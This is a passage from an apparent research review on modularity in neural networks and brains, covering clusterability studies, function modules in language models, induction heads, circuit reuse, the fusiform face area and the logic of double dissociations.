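4. Shuffle the weights at random within each layer, and cluster the shuffled copy in the same way. Repeat this 50 times.
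5. Compare the network's n-cut with those of its copies.

The shuffled copies are needed because uneven weights make any network somewhat clusterable. If most connections are missing, for example, even a random arrangement of the rest will contain some fairly separate groups. Each copy has the same weights in each layer as the original, but they connect different neurons. So if the original has a lower n-cut than all 50 copies, the difference very probably comes from how training arranged the weights.

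### How clustered trained networks are

The simplest networks in the study had four fully connected hidden layers of 256 neurons. They learned to recognise handwritten digits (MNIST) or items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and were then pruned, meaning the weakest 90% of their connections were gradually deleted. Each of the ten networks trained without further constraints had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled copies.

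The margin was small, though. On the digits, the average n-cut was 8.88, against 9.18 for the copies. With 12 clusters, this means 74% of a typical cluster's connection weight led outside it, compared with 77% in the copies and about 86% in networks before training. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of this work, called trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". It also reported a clear exception. Of ten networks trained without dropout on small photographs, only one was more clustered than all of its copies, and five were less clustered than all of theirs. These networks had learned the task poorly, with about 42% accuracy.

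Larger networks look more clustered in absolute terms. In ResNet-50, a well-known classifier of photographs, only 34.4% of a typical cluster's connection weight led outside the cluster, compared with 34.9% in shuffled copies of the network. The gap was dozens of times larger than the usual variation among copies, so it was not due to chance, but almost all of the clustering came from the network's design and its mix of weights. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022) calls image networks up to this scale "often highly clusterable", which fits the 34.4% figure, but the arrangement of the weights lowered that figure by only about half a percentage point.

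Clustering seems to depend on learning. Filan and colleagues trained some networks on 60,000 random images with random labels, which were too many to memorise. These networks learned nothing and ended up no more clustered than their copies. With only 3,000 such images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the whole set and were more clustered than every copy.

Two further experiments tested which kinds of task produce clusters. In the first, each image showed two digits side by side, and the right answer was the last digit of their sum. A network could process the two halves separately and then combine the results. After pruning, the average n-cut of these networks was 0.72 below that of their copies. For networks given two examples of the same digit and trained only to identify it, the difference was 0.11.

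The second experiment mixed handwritten digits with images of vertical lines, which the network had to count. If separate regions of a network handled separate kinds of input, the mixture should have produced lower n-cuts than either kind alone. Instead, the average for the mixture (7.96) fell between those for lines (7.36) and digits (8.88). The evidence is weak because the line images were very artificial, but it suggests that clusters form when parts of a task can run in parallel, not simply because a network handles several kinds of input.

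### Whether the clusters do distinct jobs

None of these scores measures what a cluster does. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested what clusters do in a range of image classifiers. They compared each cluster's neurons in a single layer with 19 random groups of the same size from that layer. Matching size and layer matters because silencing 50 neurons usually does more damage than silencing five, and because early and late layers do different work.

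Each group of neurons was measured for importance and coherence. A group is important if accuracy falls when its neurons are silenced, and coherent if its neurons tend to respond to the same feature of an image. If each cluster does one necessary job that no other cluster does, each cluster should be both important and coherent.

The clusters were important more often than chance would predict, but not always more important on average. Both can be true if a few clusters have large effects. For example, silencing any random group might lower accuracy by 4 points, while silencing either of two clusters out of ten lowers it by 20 points and silencing any of the other eight has no effect. The average for the clusters is also 4 points, but two of them matter far more than any random group. The statistical test that Hod and colleagues used gives extra weight to clusters like these two.

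The clusters were also reliably more coherent than random groups, but not with respect to the class of the image. In a digit classifier, this could mean that a cluster's neurons respond to the same curve or stroke, but not specifically to eights. So the clusters may correspond to intermediate steps that have no everyday name. Filan's doctoral thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), covers both studies and concludes that clustering finds important and coherent groups, although not every group it finds is both. A cluster found from the weights is therefore a reasonable place to look for a specialised part, but researchers still have to test whether it is one.

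### How the comparison changes the verdict

A network can count as modular or not, depending on what one compares it with. The table gives average n-cuts from Filan and colleagues for pruned networks. Dropout is a training method that switches off neurons at random so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one. An L1 penalty pushes weights towards zero. VGG is a larger convolutional design, trained here on small colour photographs.

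| Network | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks more clustered than all their copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, digits, dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, digits, L1 penalty | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, photographs | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, photographs, dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

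The networks trained with an L1 penalty gave the oddest results. Before pruning, their average n-cut was 9.06, so they were more clustered than untrained networks, which scored between 10.2 and 10.4, and networks trained without the penalty, which scored 10.02. But their shuffled copies averaged 6.50, so they were far less clustered than the copies. Perhaps shuffling breaks a network with few strong weights into small, nearly disconnected groups. Filan and colleagues saw something similar in a few networks trained with a related penalty, whose n-cuts fell almost to zero because small groups of neurons had become cut off.

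The comparison also depends on how the weights are shuffled. For pruned networks, Filan and colleagues made copies in which they shuffled only the remaining weights among the remaining connections. These copies were more clustered than fully shuffled ones, so part of the clustering came from which connections pruning had kept. The trained networks were still more clustered than either kind of copy.

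The number of clusters also affects the result. With four, seven or ten clusters, at least 37 of 40 fully connected networks had lower n-cuts than all of their shuffled copies, but with two clusters, none did. This is probably because the best way to cut a layered network in two is to separate its early layers from its late ones. Shuffling the weights within each layer doesn't change the total weight between one layer and the next, so this division has the same n-cut in the copies as in the original.

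Q compares a network's connections with a random pairing of connection ends. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, question whether this is the right baseline when researchers apply Q to similarities between neurons instead of to connections. Neurons that all receive the same image may well have correlated activity even if they share no particular job. It is unclear how much similarity to expect for that reason alone, and so how much would suggest a module.

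### What drives a neuron and what it affects

Lange and colleagues also found that the clusters depend on how they measured similarity between neurons. They compared two families of measures. Upstream measures count neurons as similar if the same inputs drive them, for instance if their activations rise and fall together across many images. Downstream measures count neurons as similar if they have similar effects on the network's output, or if the effect of one on the network's error depends on how active the other is.

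Suppose two neurons in a language model both respond to plural nouns, but one makes the verb "are" more likely and the other makes the pronoun "they" more likely. An upstream measure would group them together, but a downstream measure might well separate them. The right grouping depends on what one means by a module. Coltheart's domain specificity is most naturally an upstream notion, because it concerns the inputs a part handles, while functional specialisation concerns what the part contributes to the result.

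Lange and colleagues trained 270 small networks on handwritten digits, discarded the 21 least accurate, and divided each hidden layer of 64 neurons into the clusters with the highest Q. They used four upstream and four downstream measures, and expected all eight to give much the same clusters. Measures of the same kind usually agreed, but upstream and downstream measures agreed very little. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, so that part can't be evidence of anything the networks had learned.

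These were tiny networks doing a simple task, and the mismatch could be smaller or larger in a language model. Still, it is a reason to be cautious when comparing the earlier studies of language models. Armstrong and colleagues selected neurons by their activity, an upstream criterion. Han and colleagues used a score that multiplies a change in a neuron's activity by the estimated effect of that change on the answer, so a neuron needs both to score highly. They also grouped tasks by the neurons they share, which is different from grouping neurons.

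Dropout raised Q more than anything else Lange and colleagues tried, although they had predicted that it would lower Q by spreading each job over many neurons. The number of clusters hardly changed, but the neurons within each cluster became near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one could replace another that was silenced. The same effect may explain why dropout lowered the n-cuts in the table. A set of near-copies scores well as a cluster, but it is a sign of redundancy more than of a division of labour.

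### Separate wiring without separate work

The most direct test of whether structural modularity produces functional modularity is to build a network with structural modules and see what each one learns to do. Béna and Goodman (2025) did this with two groups of 25 neurons in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*. Each group was densely connected internally and received its own image of a digit. The right answer depended on both digits, but the groups needed to share very little to find it, ideally just one bit about whether the digits were odd or even.

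Béna and Goodman controlled the structural modularity by changing p, the fraction of possible connections between the groups that were present. For two equal groups with every internal connection in place,

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Q is 0 when every possible connection exists and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when no connections run between the groups. At Q = 0.4, p is 1/9, so about 69 of the 625 possible connections between the groups exist. By this measure, the network is slightly more modular than the two triangles, which scored 0.36.

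They measured specialisation in three ways. They trained a separate classifier to identify each digit from one group's activity, silenced one group to see which digit became harder to identify, and varied one digit while holding the other fixed to see how much each group's activity changed. In a fully specialised network, each group would carry information only about its own digit. All three measures showed only weak specialisation even when Q was above 0.4, and rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. A few dozen connections are apparently enough for each group to receive much more information about the other's digit than the task requires.

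Specialisation was stronger when neurons and connections were scarce, and when the two digits were unrelated, since otherwise knowing one reveals something about the other. When both groups received both digits, they specialised only if each was too small to recognise both digits by itself. A transformer's components all read from the same residual stream, so they are more like groups with shared inputs than groups with separate ones. There is therefore little reason to expect connectivity alone to make them specialise, although results from such small networks may not carry over.

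Some larger networks do specialise along structural lines. *Branch Specialization*, an article on vision networks, reports that when layers split into separate branches, neurons with related functions tend to gather in the same branch. This is consistent with Béna and Goodman's results if the branches exchange little or nothing before they rejoin, because that puts them near the extreme end of the scale. The article also presents evidence that similar groupings exist in networks without branches, so functional modularity might exist without much structural modularity. One reason to expect this, given by Lange and colleagues, is that distinct jobs often need to share information. For example, knowing what an object is can help a visual system work out where it is.

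### Labelled groups of neurons in a language model

The recent work on language models mostly groups neurons by activity. The "function modules" mentioned at the start of this report come from Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, who studied three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They recorded how active each neuron was on each of a large set of texts, relative to that neuron's usual level. Then they sorted the neurons and the texts into the same number of groups at once, pairing each group of neurons with a group of texts. The algorithm looks for the sorting that maximises

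average activity of neurons on the texts paired with them × balance

The balance term is the harmonic mean of the groups' sizes, where a group's size is its number of neurons times its number of texts. Without it, the algorithm could produce one huge group and several trivial ones. The algorithm starts from a rough grouping, moves each neuron to the group that gives the highest score, does the same for each text, and repeats until nothing moves. Yu and colleagues named the groups by having a language model summarise texts on which each group was highly active.

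The groups carry information about the subject of a text. With ten groups in the largest model, a simple classifier given only the average activity of each group identified the category of new texts with 75% accuracy, compared with 73% for groups from the best of five other clustering methods. With 20 groups, the figures were 82% and 80%. So a label such as "Algorithmic Programming" is probably at least partly accurate about which texts make those neurons unusually active.

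It is unclear whether the groups are "decoupled", as the title describes them. The algorithm assigns every neuron to exactly one group, so the groups could not overlap in any model. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification and that a neuron may take part in other functions. They also show that each group is more active on its own texts than on other groups' texts, but the algorithm chooses the groups to produce that pattern and would find some grouping even in random numbers. The main article compares the method with other clustering algorithms but does not report running it on shuffled activity, which would show how much of the pattern to expect by chance.

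The apparent hierarchy of functions is weak evidence for a similar reason. With ten groups, there is one for writing, and with 20, there are separate groups for creative, formal and professional writing. But an algorithm that has to produce 20 groups instead of ten must make finer divisions, and texts about similar things are likely to stay near each other. The method also sorts whole neurons, so it would miss a part that works in a subspace spread across many neurons.

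The labels are based only on the texts that activate a group. The language model that writes them is not shown what the group does with those texts. Neurons that are active on computer programs might help to write correct code, keep track of brackets, or make ordinary English words less likely. The texts would look the same in all three cases, and so would the label. Most of the neurons in the information retrieval group are in the lower layers, and Yu and colleagues conclude from this that information retrieval needs only those layers. This goes beyond their evidence, which shows only where neurons respond to such texts. An intervention would be needed to show which layers the model needs.

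The main article reports no ablations of the groups. An obvious next step is to silence the "Algorithmic Programming" group and, as Hod and colleagues did, compare the damage with that from silencing random groups of the same size in the same layers. If the label is accurate, performance should drop a lot on programming and much less on, say, translation. If it dropped equally on both, the group would still be a real pattern in the model's activity, but calling it a programming module would be misleading.

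## Domain specificity and the reuse of parts across tasks

A group of neurons can be specific to computer programming in one sense and not in another. Researchers use the word for at least three properties:

- Selectivity: the part responds mostly to one subject matter.
- Exclusive necessity: work on one subject matter fails without the part, while other work does not.
- A single operation: the part always does the same thing, whatever the subject matter.

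Neurons that are selective for one task may also be needed for others. The code-favouring neurons that Armstrong and colleagues silenced also mattered for mathematical word problems. Selectivity can also arise without learning. In an abstract for the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) compared responses to faces and 15 other classes of image in AlexNet, a vision network, and found face-selective units in an untrained version with random weights.

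According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor defined domain specificity by the range of questions a system can answer, while others define it by the range of inputs that activate the system. A system that responds to every image but only works out whose face is in it has a narrow domain by Fodor's definition and a broad one by the other.

### How an induction head works

Induction heads, which do one job on any subject matter, are a useful test case. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a mechanism that needs two attention heads in different layers. In the earlier example, "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it works like this:

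1. In an earlier layer, a "previous-token head" adds to each position a record of the token before it. The position of "sat" now holds the information that "cat" came just before.
2. At the second "cat", the induction head looks for an earlier position whose record matches the current token. It finds "sat".
3. The induction head copies "sat" to the current position as a likely next token.

The mechanism needs two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, "sat" and the second "cat" have no information in common at the start. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the design of some models. An attention head finds a position by matching against a list of numbers there, called a key. They mixed each key with the one before it:

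new key at position j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1

The model learns s, a value between 0 and 1, during training. The mixing replaces the previous-token head, so a single layer should be enough. One-layer models with this change learned to make much better use of earlier text, unlike ordinary one-layer models.

To identify induction heads, Olsson and colleagues give a model the same sequence of random tokens twice in a row. A head qualifies if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and makes that token more likely. Random tokens have no subject matter, so a head that passes can't be relying on knowledge of a particular subject. But the test shows only one thing the head can do. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that passed also helped translate between English, French and German, by attending to the word whose translation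 came next. Another helped label phrases such as "purple frog" according to whether they began with a colour or a month and ended with an animal or a fruit. It placed about 65% of its attention on earlier examples from the same category as the current phrase.

"Copy the next token" may describe what induction heads do too narrowly. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that the two-layer circuit can also match contexts approximately, by combining evidence from several partial matches. There may also be more than one kind of induction head. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) searched for heads using random tokens, then using names that span several tokens, and found largely different heads. After they removed the heads found with random tokens, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate words. Removing the heads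 found with names instead made the model worse at translating words and producing synonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. The model could copy English words after either removal, presumably because either set of heads was enough. A search with random tokens alone would have missed the heads that copy meanings.

Induction heads are necessary for some tasks. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models predicted artificial sequences from patterns earlier in each sequence. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance when their induction heads were silenced, while silencing the same number of other heads made little difference. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance.

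Other parts matter to such tasks too. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that silencing the top induction head in Pythia-70m, a very small model, lowered a copying score by 1.41, while silencing the MLP block in the same layer lowered it by 2.16.

### What the fusiform face area is specific to

Neuroscientists have argued for almost 30 years about what one small area of the human brain is specific to. In 1997, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues used brain imaging to find an area of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, that was more active when people saw faces than when they saw assorted common objects. *Gender differences in hemispheric asymmetry for face processing* recounts their conclusion that this "fusiform face area" might be specifically involved in perceiving faces.

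Faces differ from assorted objects in more than subject matter. People usually need to know whose face they are looking at, but they rarely need to tell similar chairs apart. They also have a lifetime of practice with faces. So the area might distinguish between members of any class of similar things that a person knows well.

*Expertise for cars and birds recruits brain areas involved in face recognition* (Gauthier, Skudlarski and colleagues, 2000) tested this idea on people with unusual expertise. According to Science News' *Keys to expertise in the brain*, the area responded to makes of car in 11 car experts and to species of bird in 8 bird experts. Neither group showed this response to the other group's specialty. *FFA* (Tarr and Gauthier, 2000) proposed that the initials should stand for "flexible fusiform area". On this view, the area is specific to an operation, and it looks specific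 to faces because nearly everyone is an expert on faces. But Science News also reports that the area's activity rose markedly in both groups when they saw familiar objects such as a chair, which neither account obviously predicts.

Gauthier and colleagues had also trained people to recognise "Greebles", a family of artificial figures, and found that the area began to respond to them. Critics objected that Greebles look like faces. In 2011, Brants and colleagues trained eight people and found that, even before training, the area responded more to upright Greebles than to upside-down ones, as it did with faces. They concluded that people had seen Greebles as faces all along.

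Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles*, trained two groups of eight students in different ways. The fusiform face area's response to Greebles increased in only one group, and only after training. This favours the expertise explanation, because Greebles looked as much like faces before training as after it, although the groups were small. Liu and colleagues also reviewed earlier experiments and found that the area does not reliably respond more to upright faces than to inverted ones. The comparison that Brants and colleagues used was therefore a poor test of whether the area treats something as a face.

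The choice of comparison can decide whether an area seems selective. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* describes a study of infant macaques whose brains responded more to films of faces than to films of scenes, but did not respond more to faces than to objects until later in development. Researchers who had compared faces only with scenes would have dated the face area too early. The boundaries of the domain are also uncertain. In *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, the human face area responded more to animal faces, cartoon faces and objects that happen to look like faces than to ordinary objects, so "faces" in the everyday sense is too narrow a description of what drives it.

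The most detailed recent evidence comes from single cells in macaques. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, recorded from face-selective cells while monkeys looked at 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects. They described every image by the same set of visual features and found which combination made each cell respond most. If a cell performs one operation on all images, this combination should be the same for faces and objects.

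For about the first 100 milliseconds after an image appeared, the cells used much the same code for faces and other objects. They then switched to a different code in less than 20 milliseconds, but only if the image was a face. In one of the two brain areas studied, 62% of the cells reversed their response to the main features that distinguish faces from objects, and new responses appeared to details that help tell one face from another. The same cells therefore use a general code at first, which suits detecting a face, and then a code specific to faces, which suits identifying one.

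Shi and colleagues consider the debate over domain specificity resolved. They have good evidence against the view that these cells treat all objects alike. But their experiment doesn't rule out expertise as the cause, because the comparison objects were diverse and monkeys, like people, see faces all their lives. A better test of expertise would use monkeys that had learned to tell apart many members of another class of objects.

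The same difficulty applies to claims about language models. Neurons that are more active on computer code than on novels might be responding to brackets, indentation or unusual symbols. Comparing code with mathematical formulas and tables of data would be a more demanding test.

### Why a network might separate faces from objects

Dobs and colleagues (2022) used artificial vision networks to ask why a brain would separate faces from other objects. As *A tale of two lexica* describes, they trained two networks of the same design, one to categorise faces and the other to categorise objects. Each network did worse than the other on the task it wasn't trained for. Features that suit one task apparently suit the other less well, so a system that has to do both may benefit from keeping them separate. When Dobs and colleagues trained networks on both tasks, the networks did separate the two.

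A face system separated in this way may still respond to things other than real faces. In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) found that networks optimised to recognise both faces and objects came to treat illusory faces in objects much as people do.

### Neural reuse

The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson's theory of neural reuse suggests that most brain regions serve many tasks, because evolution tends to give existing circuits new uses instead of building new ones. Broca's area, for example, is best known for its role in language, but imaging studies have also linked it to processing the structure of music and to imagining movement. Citing Anderson, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a system may occupy a small area of the brain without being the only system that uses that area.

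Philosophers who accept the evidence for reuse have asked what kind of module is compatible with it. Systems as large as vision or language seem to be ruled out because they share too many of their parts. The best remaining candidates are very small, such as columns of brain cells that each handle some aspect of detecting edges or judging depth. Even these may not be modules if what a column does depends heavily on which other circuits are active, because the column may then have no single operation.

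An induction head resembles these small candidates because it does a limited job that many tasks can use. But the problem of context arises in language models too. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) studied attention heads whose output reflects the task set by a prompt. Different tasks could use the same head and get different outputs from it. When instructions and examples were used to prompt the same task, 73% of the heads were the same on average, and these shared heads produced the same outputs. Showing that two tasks reuse an operation therefore requires comparing what the shared parts do in each task.

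### Learning the same operation twice

Reuse is not guaranteed even where it would clearly help. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for it with weight masks, which pick out the weights a network needs for part of its task. The method works like this:

1. Train a network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
2. Train a mask that keeps or deletes each weight. The training rewards accuracy on one part of the task and penalises every weight kept.
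3. Treat the remaining weights as the module for that part.
4. Invert the mask, so that it deletes only those weights, and test what the network can still do.

In one experiment, a network received four numbers and had to add the first two and the last two separately, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. One adding module would have been enough for both sums, but the networks learned two. When Csordás and colleagues deleted the weights needed for the first sum from a simple feedforward network, accuracy fell to 20% on that sum but was still 94% on the second. In a recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps and so could have used one adder twice, accuracy was 2% on the first sum and 100% on the second. The results were similar when the recurrent network was shown one pair of numbers at a time.

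Another network had to add or multiply the same two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both. The two operations shared many weights in the first and last layers and fewer in between. Sharing therefore depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on whether the operations were alike. Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing makes reuse difficult. To reuse an adder, a network has to bring different numbers to the same place in the same form and then send each answer to a different place, which is hard to learn with ordinary connections.

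A small transformer showed a similar failure on commands such as "jump twice", which it had to translate into "JUMP JUMP", even though attention heads move information around and might be expected to help. Csordás and colleagues first trained the model on all kinds of command. They then trained a mask on examples that included "jump" alone and other verbs with "twice", but no combinations with "jump". The masked model did much worse on those combinations. The mask must have deleted weights that the model used for them, although the rule for "twice" is the same for every verb.

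These experiments reveal a complication for language models. Every task a language model performs has the same kind of input and output, so we should expect tasks to share some parts even if they have nothing else in common.

### Two tasks that share most of their heads

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found much more reuse between two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a small language model by current standards. In the first task, the model reads that Matthew and Robert had fun at school, then has to complete a sentence about who Robert gave a ring to. The correct answer is "Matthew". In the second, it reads a list such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the colour of the pencil.

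They traced each circuit by replacing a head's output with its value on another input and following the effect along chosen paths. Of the 32 attention heads in at least one circuit, 25 were in both, an overlap of 78%. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of heads the size of these circuits would overlap by only about 4%.

The shared heads also do similar jobs. In both tasks, induction heads and similar heads detect that a word has occurred before, and "mover heads" later copy the answer from the text. The tasks differ mainly in how the repetition guides the copying. In the names task, "inhibition heads" steer the mover heads away from the repeated name. In the colours task, a different group of heads supplies the mover heads with information about which object the question is about.

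Merullo and colleagues also examined two less similar tasks: choosing a plausible end year for an event and naming a country's capital. The circuit for years shared 22% of its components with the colours task and 17% with the names task. The circuit for capitals shared 25% with each. Calculated the same way, as a share of a single circuit, the colours task shared 89% of its heads (25 of 28) with the names task, so the contrast is larger than it first appears.

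The model answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. The inhibition heads were active on this task but spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues intervened on these heads and on one other, which lowers the probability of whatever it attends to. Forcing them all to attend to the wrong colours raised accuracy to 93.7%. This alone proves little, because the intervention in effect marked which answers were wrong. Better evidence is that the mover heads downstream then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the names circuit. So at least part of the circuit works the same way in both tasks.

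Merullo and colleagues chose the colours task because it seemed to need a strategy similar to that of the names task, so the 78% figure doesn't estimate how much language models reuse their parts in general. In a preliminary look at larger models, they compared the ten most important heads for each task and found that the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet five of the ten heads for the names task in GPT-2 XL did the same kind of job in the colours task, though they were not among the most important there. Perhaps a larger model has several heads that can do a given job and uses different ones for different tasks. Two tasks can therefore use the same algorithm with little overlap between their most important parts.

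### Combining circuits

If circuits are reusable modules, researchers should be able to combine them. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, tried this with a transformer of about 58 million parameters they had trained to edit strings of symbols. They found a circuit of neurons for each of ten operations. Given ABC, for example, "repeat" produces ABCABC, "reverse" produces CBA, and "echo" produces ABCC.

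Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could do echo, but a circuit containing the neurons of both got 78% of echo examples right. Other combinations worked less well. When Mondorf and colleagues joined the reverse circuit to the circuit for "swap", which exchanges the first and last symbols, the result was only 33% accurate on "shift", which moves the first symbol to the end. It was also only 45% accurate at reversing strings, while the reverse circuit alone was up to 96% accurate. Fully independent modules would not interfere with each other like this.

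Most pairs of circuits overlapped by 20 to 30%, by the same measure as the 78% above. That is less impressive than it sounds because the circuits were large. If two circuits each contain a share p of the neurons, chosen at random, their expected overlap is about

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

The circuits for reverse, swap and shift overlapped by 36 to 42%. Random circuits would overlap by at most about 24%, the figure for two circuits as large as the largest one, which contained 39% of the neurons. Yet the reverse, swap and shift circuits were worse at each other's tasks than many circuits with less overlap. The amount of overlap evidently does not reliably indicate whether one circuit can do another's task.

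### What shared parts can mean

Two tasks may share parts because they use the same algorithm, or because every task needs those parts, for example to recognise words or produce an answer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found 17 components common to the circuits for six tasks in the language model Llama-3.2-3B. Fourteen were whole MLP blocks and only three were attention heads, which suggests general-purpose parts more than a shared algorithm. Removing the shared parts and testing the model on unrelated tasks can help distinguish between these explanations.

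The form of the answer can also make two tasks look more alike than they are. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) examined whether the same attention heads weigh evidence in a symbolic task and in a version written in ordinary language. Some heads affected both tasks, but both required a yes or no answer, so these heads might weigh the evidence or might only help turn a conclusion into "yes" or "no". Changing the form of the answer in one task would help distinguish these possibilities.

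Differences between circuits can also mislead. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied the attention heads behind contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to reuse material from its prompt. Earlier researchers had described these heads as task-specific, and searches on different relations, such as country to capital, do return different sets of heads. But each set contained a strong component that also worked for unrelated relations. A search on a single task cannot show that the heads it finds are specific to that task, because it doesn't test them on others.

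## What a double dissociation shows

To learn whether a part serves only one task, an experimenter has to damage it and then test performance on other tasks too. Neuropsychologists have long reasoned this way about people with brain damage, and they call it a dissociation when damage impairs one ability much more than another. In a double dissociation, two people show opposite patterns, each keeping the ability the other has lost. Many neuropsychologists have treated this as the best evidence that two abilities depend on separate modules.

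*Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) describes a well-known example from reading, involving two patients, KT and WB. KT read 100% of regular and invented words, but only 47% of irregular words. WB read 90% of real words but couldn't read even the simplest invented words.

One explanation is that people have two routes from print to speech. The first looks up whole words in a mental dictionary, and the second applies rules about which letters make which sounds. A reader needs the dictionary to know that "pint" doesn't rhyme with "mint", and needs the rules to pronounce an invented word such as "slint". On this account, KT's injury damaged the dictionary route and WB's damaged the rule route.

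In general form, the inference runs:

1. One person's brain damage impairs task A much more than task B.
2. Another person's damage impairs task B much more than task A.
3. Damage removes or weakens parts of the mind but adds none, and the undamaged parts go on working as before.
4. Both people's minds had the same arrangement of parts before the damage.
5. So task A depends on a module that task B doesn't need, and task B on a module that task A doesn't need.

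Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, calls the third premise subtractivity and the fourth universality. Both are debatable for people, but artificial networks satisfy them easily because ablation leaves the remaining weights unchanged and an experimenter can damage many copies of the same network. The harder problem for both brains and networks is that the conclusion may be false even when all four premises are true.

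A single dissociation is weaker evidence because one task may be harder than the other. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice gave the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Nobody would conclude that common and rare words have separate reading systems. Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced double dissociation in 1955, had the same worry about patients whose temporal-lobe damage impaired their vision but not their sense of touch. Both senses might depend on the temporal lobes, with vision more easily disrupted. Teuber therefore also wanted to see damage elsewhere in the brain produce the opposite pattern. Later neuropsychologists still required opposite patterns, but no longer required the damage to be in different places.

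### One resource, two tasks

Opposite patterns don't always rule out a difference in difficulty. The scores in this table are invented:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter lesion | 60% | 90% |
| Heavier lesion | 40% | 10% |

A single shared resource can produce what looks like a double dissociation. Suppose two tasks use the same pool of neurons, and one lesion leaves 60% of the pool intact while another leaves 40%. Scores on task 1 fall in proportion to the loss, while scores on task 2 change little until about half of the pool is gone and then collapse. Performance is then better on task 2 after the lighter lesion and better on task 1 after the heavier one. Shallice called such a pattern a resource artefact.

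The patient with the lighter lesion does better on both tasks. If having more of the resource never hurts performance on either task, the patient with more of it must do at least as well as the other on both. A single resource therefore can't explain a true cross-over, in which one patient is better than the other at task 1 and worse at task 2. Shallice's remedy was to compare the two patients on each task, as well as comparing each patient's own two scores.

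KT and WB probably pass this test. KT was far better at invented words. WB was probably better at irregular words, since WB's 90% is well above KT's 47%, although the 90% covers real words of every kind.

Even if each patient scores in the normal range on one of the tasks, a single resource could still explain both patients' scores. Davies points out that the difference between the patients on one task may be too small to be statistically significant.

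### Dunn and Kirsner's test

Even a true cross-over can come from a single process if that process helps one task and hinders the other. For example, a stronger tendency to pronounce words by rule would help someone read "slint" but hurt their reading of "pint". Two people who differed only in this tendency could show a double dissociation.

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed a stricter test that allows for this possibility. It looks for what they called a reversed association, which is any non-monotonic relation between two tasks. A relation is monotonic if scores on one task only ever rise, or only ever fall, as scores on the other rise. Suppose a third lesion in the invented example leaves task 1 at 80% and task 2 at 30%. In order of their task 1 scores, the lesions are now:

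| Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|
| 40% | 10% |
| 60% | 90% |
| 80% | 30% |

When the lesions are put in order of their task 1 scores, scores on task 2 rise and then fall. A single process can't produce this pattern if improving the process always moves each task's score in one direction. That order would then also rank the lesions by how well the process works, so task 2 scores would have to rise steadily or fall steadily. The test needs at least one pair of lesions for which the two scores move together and another pair for which they move in opposite directions, so two patients are not enough because they provide only one pair.

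In *Beyond Existence*, Kadlec and van Rooij (2003) showed that whether a dissociation rules out a single process depends on how that process is assumed to affect the tasks. If both tasks improve whenever the process works better, an ordinary cross-over is enough to rule out a single process. But if improving the process can help a task up to a point and then hinder it, even a reversed association isn't enough.

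They also found a mistake in Dunn and Kirsner's argument. Dunn and Kirsner had claimed that a reversed association requires processes that are functionally independent, meaning that neither determines the other. In Kadlec and van Rooij's counter-example, one process has strength p and a second process always has strength −p². If a task depends on the sum of the two,

score = p − p²

The score rises until p reaches 0.5 and then falls. If the score on another task depends only on p, the two scores have a non-monotonic relation, even though p determines both. A reversed association can therefore show that there is more than one process without showing that damage could remove one and spare the other.

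### Systems without modules

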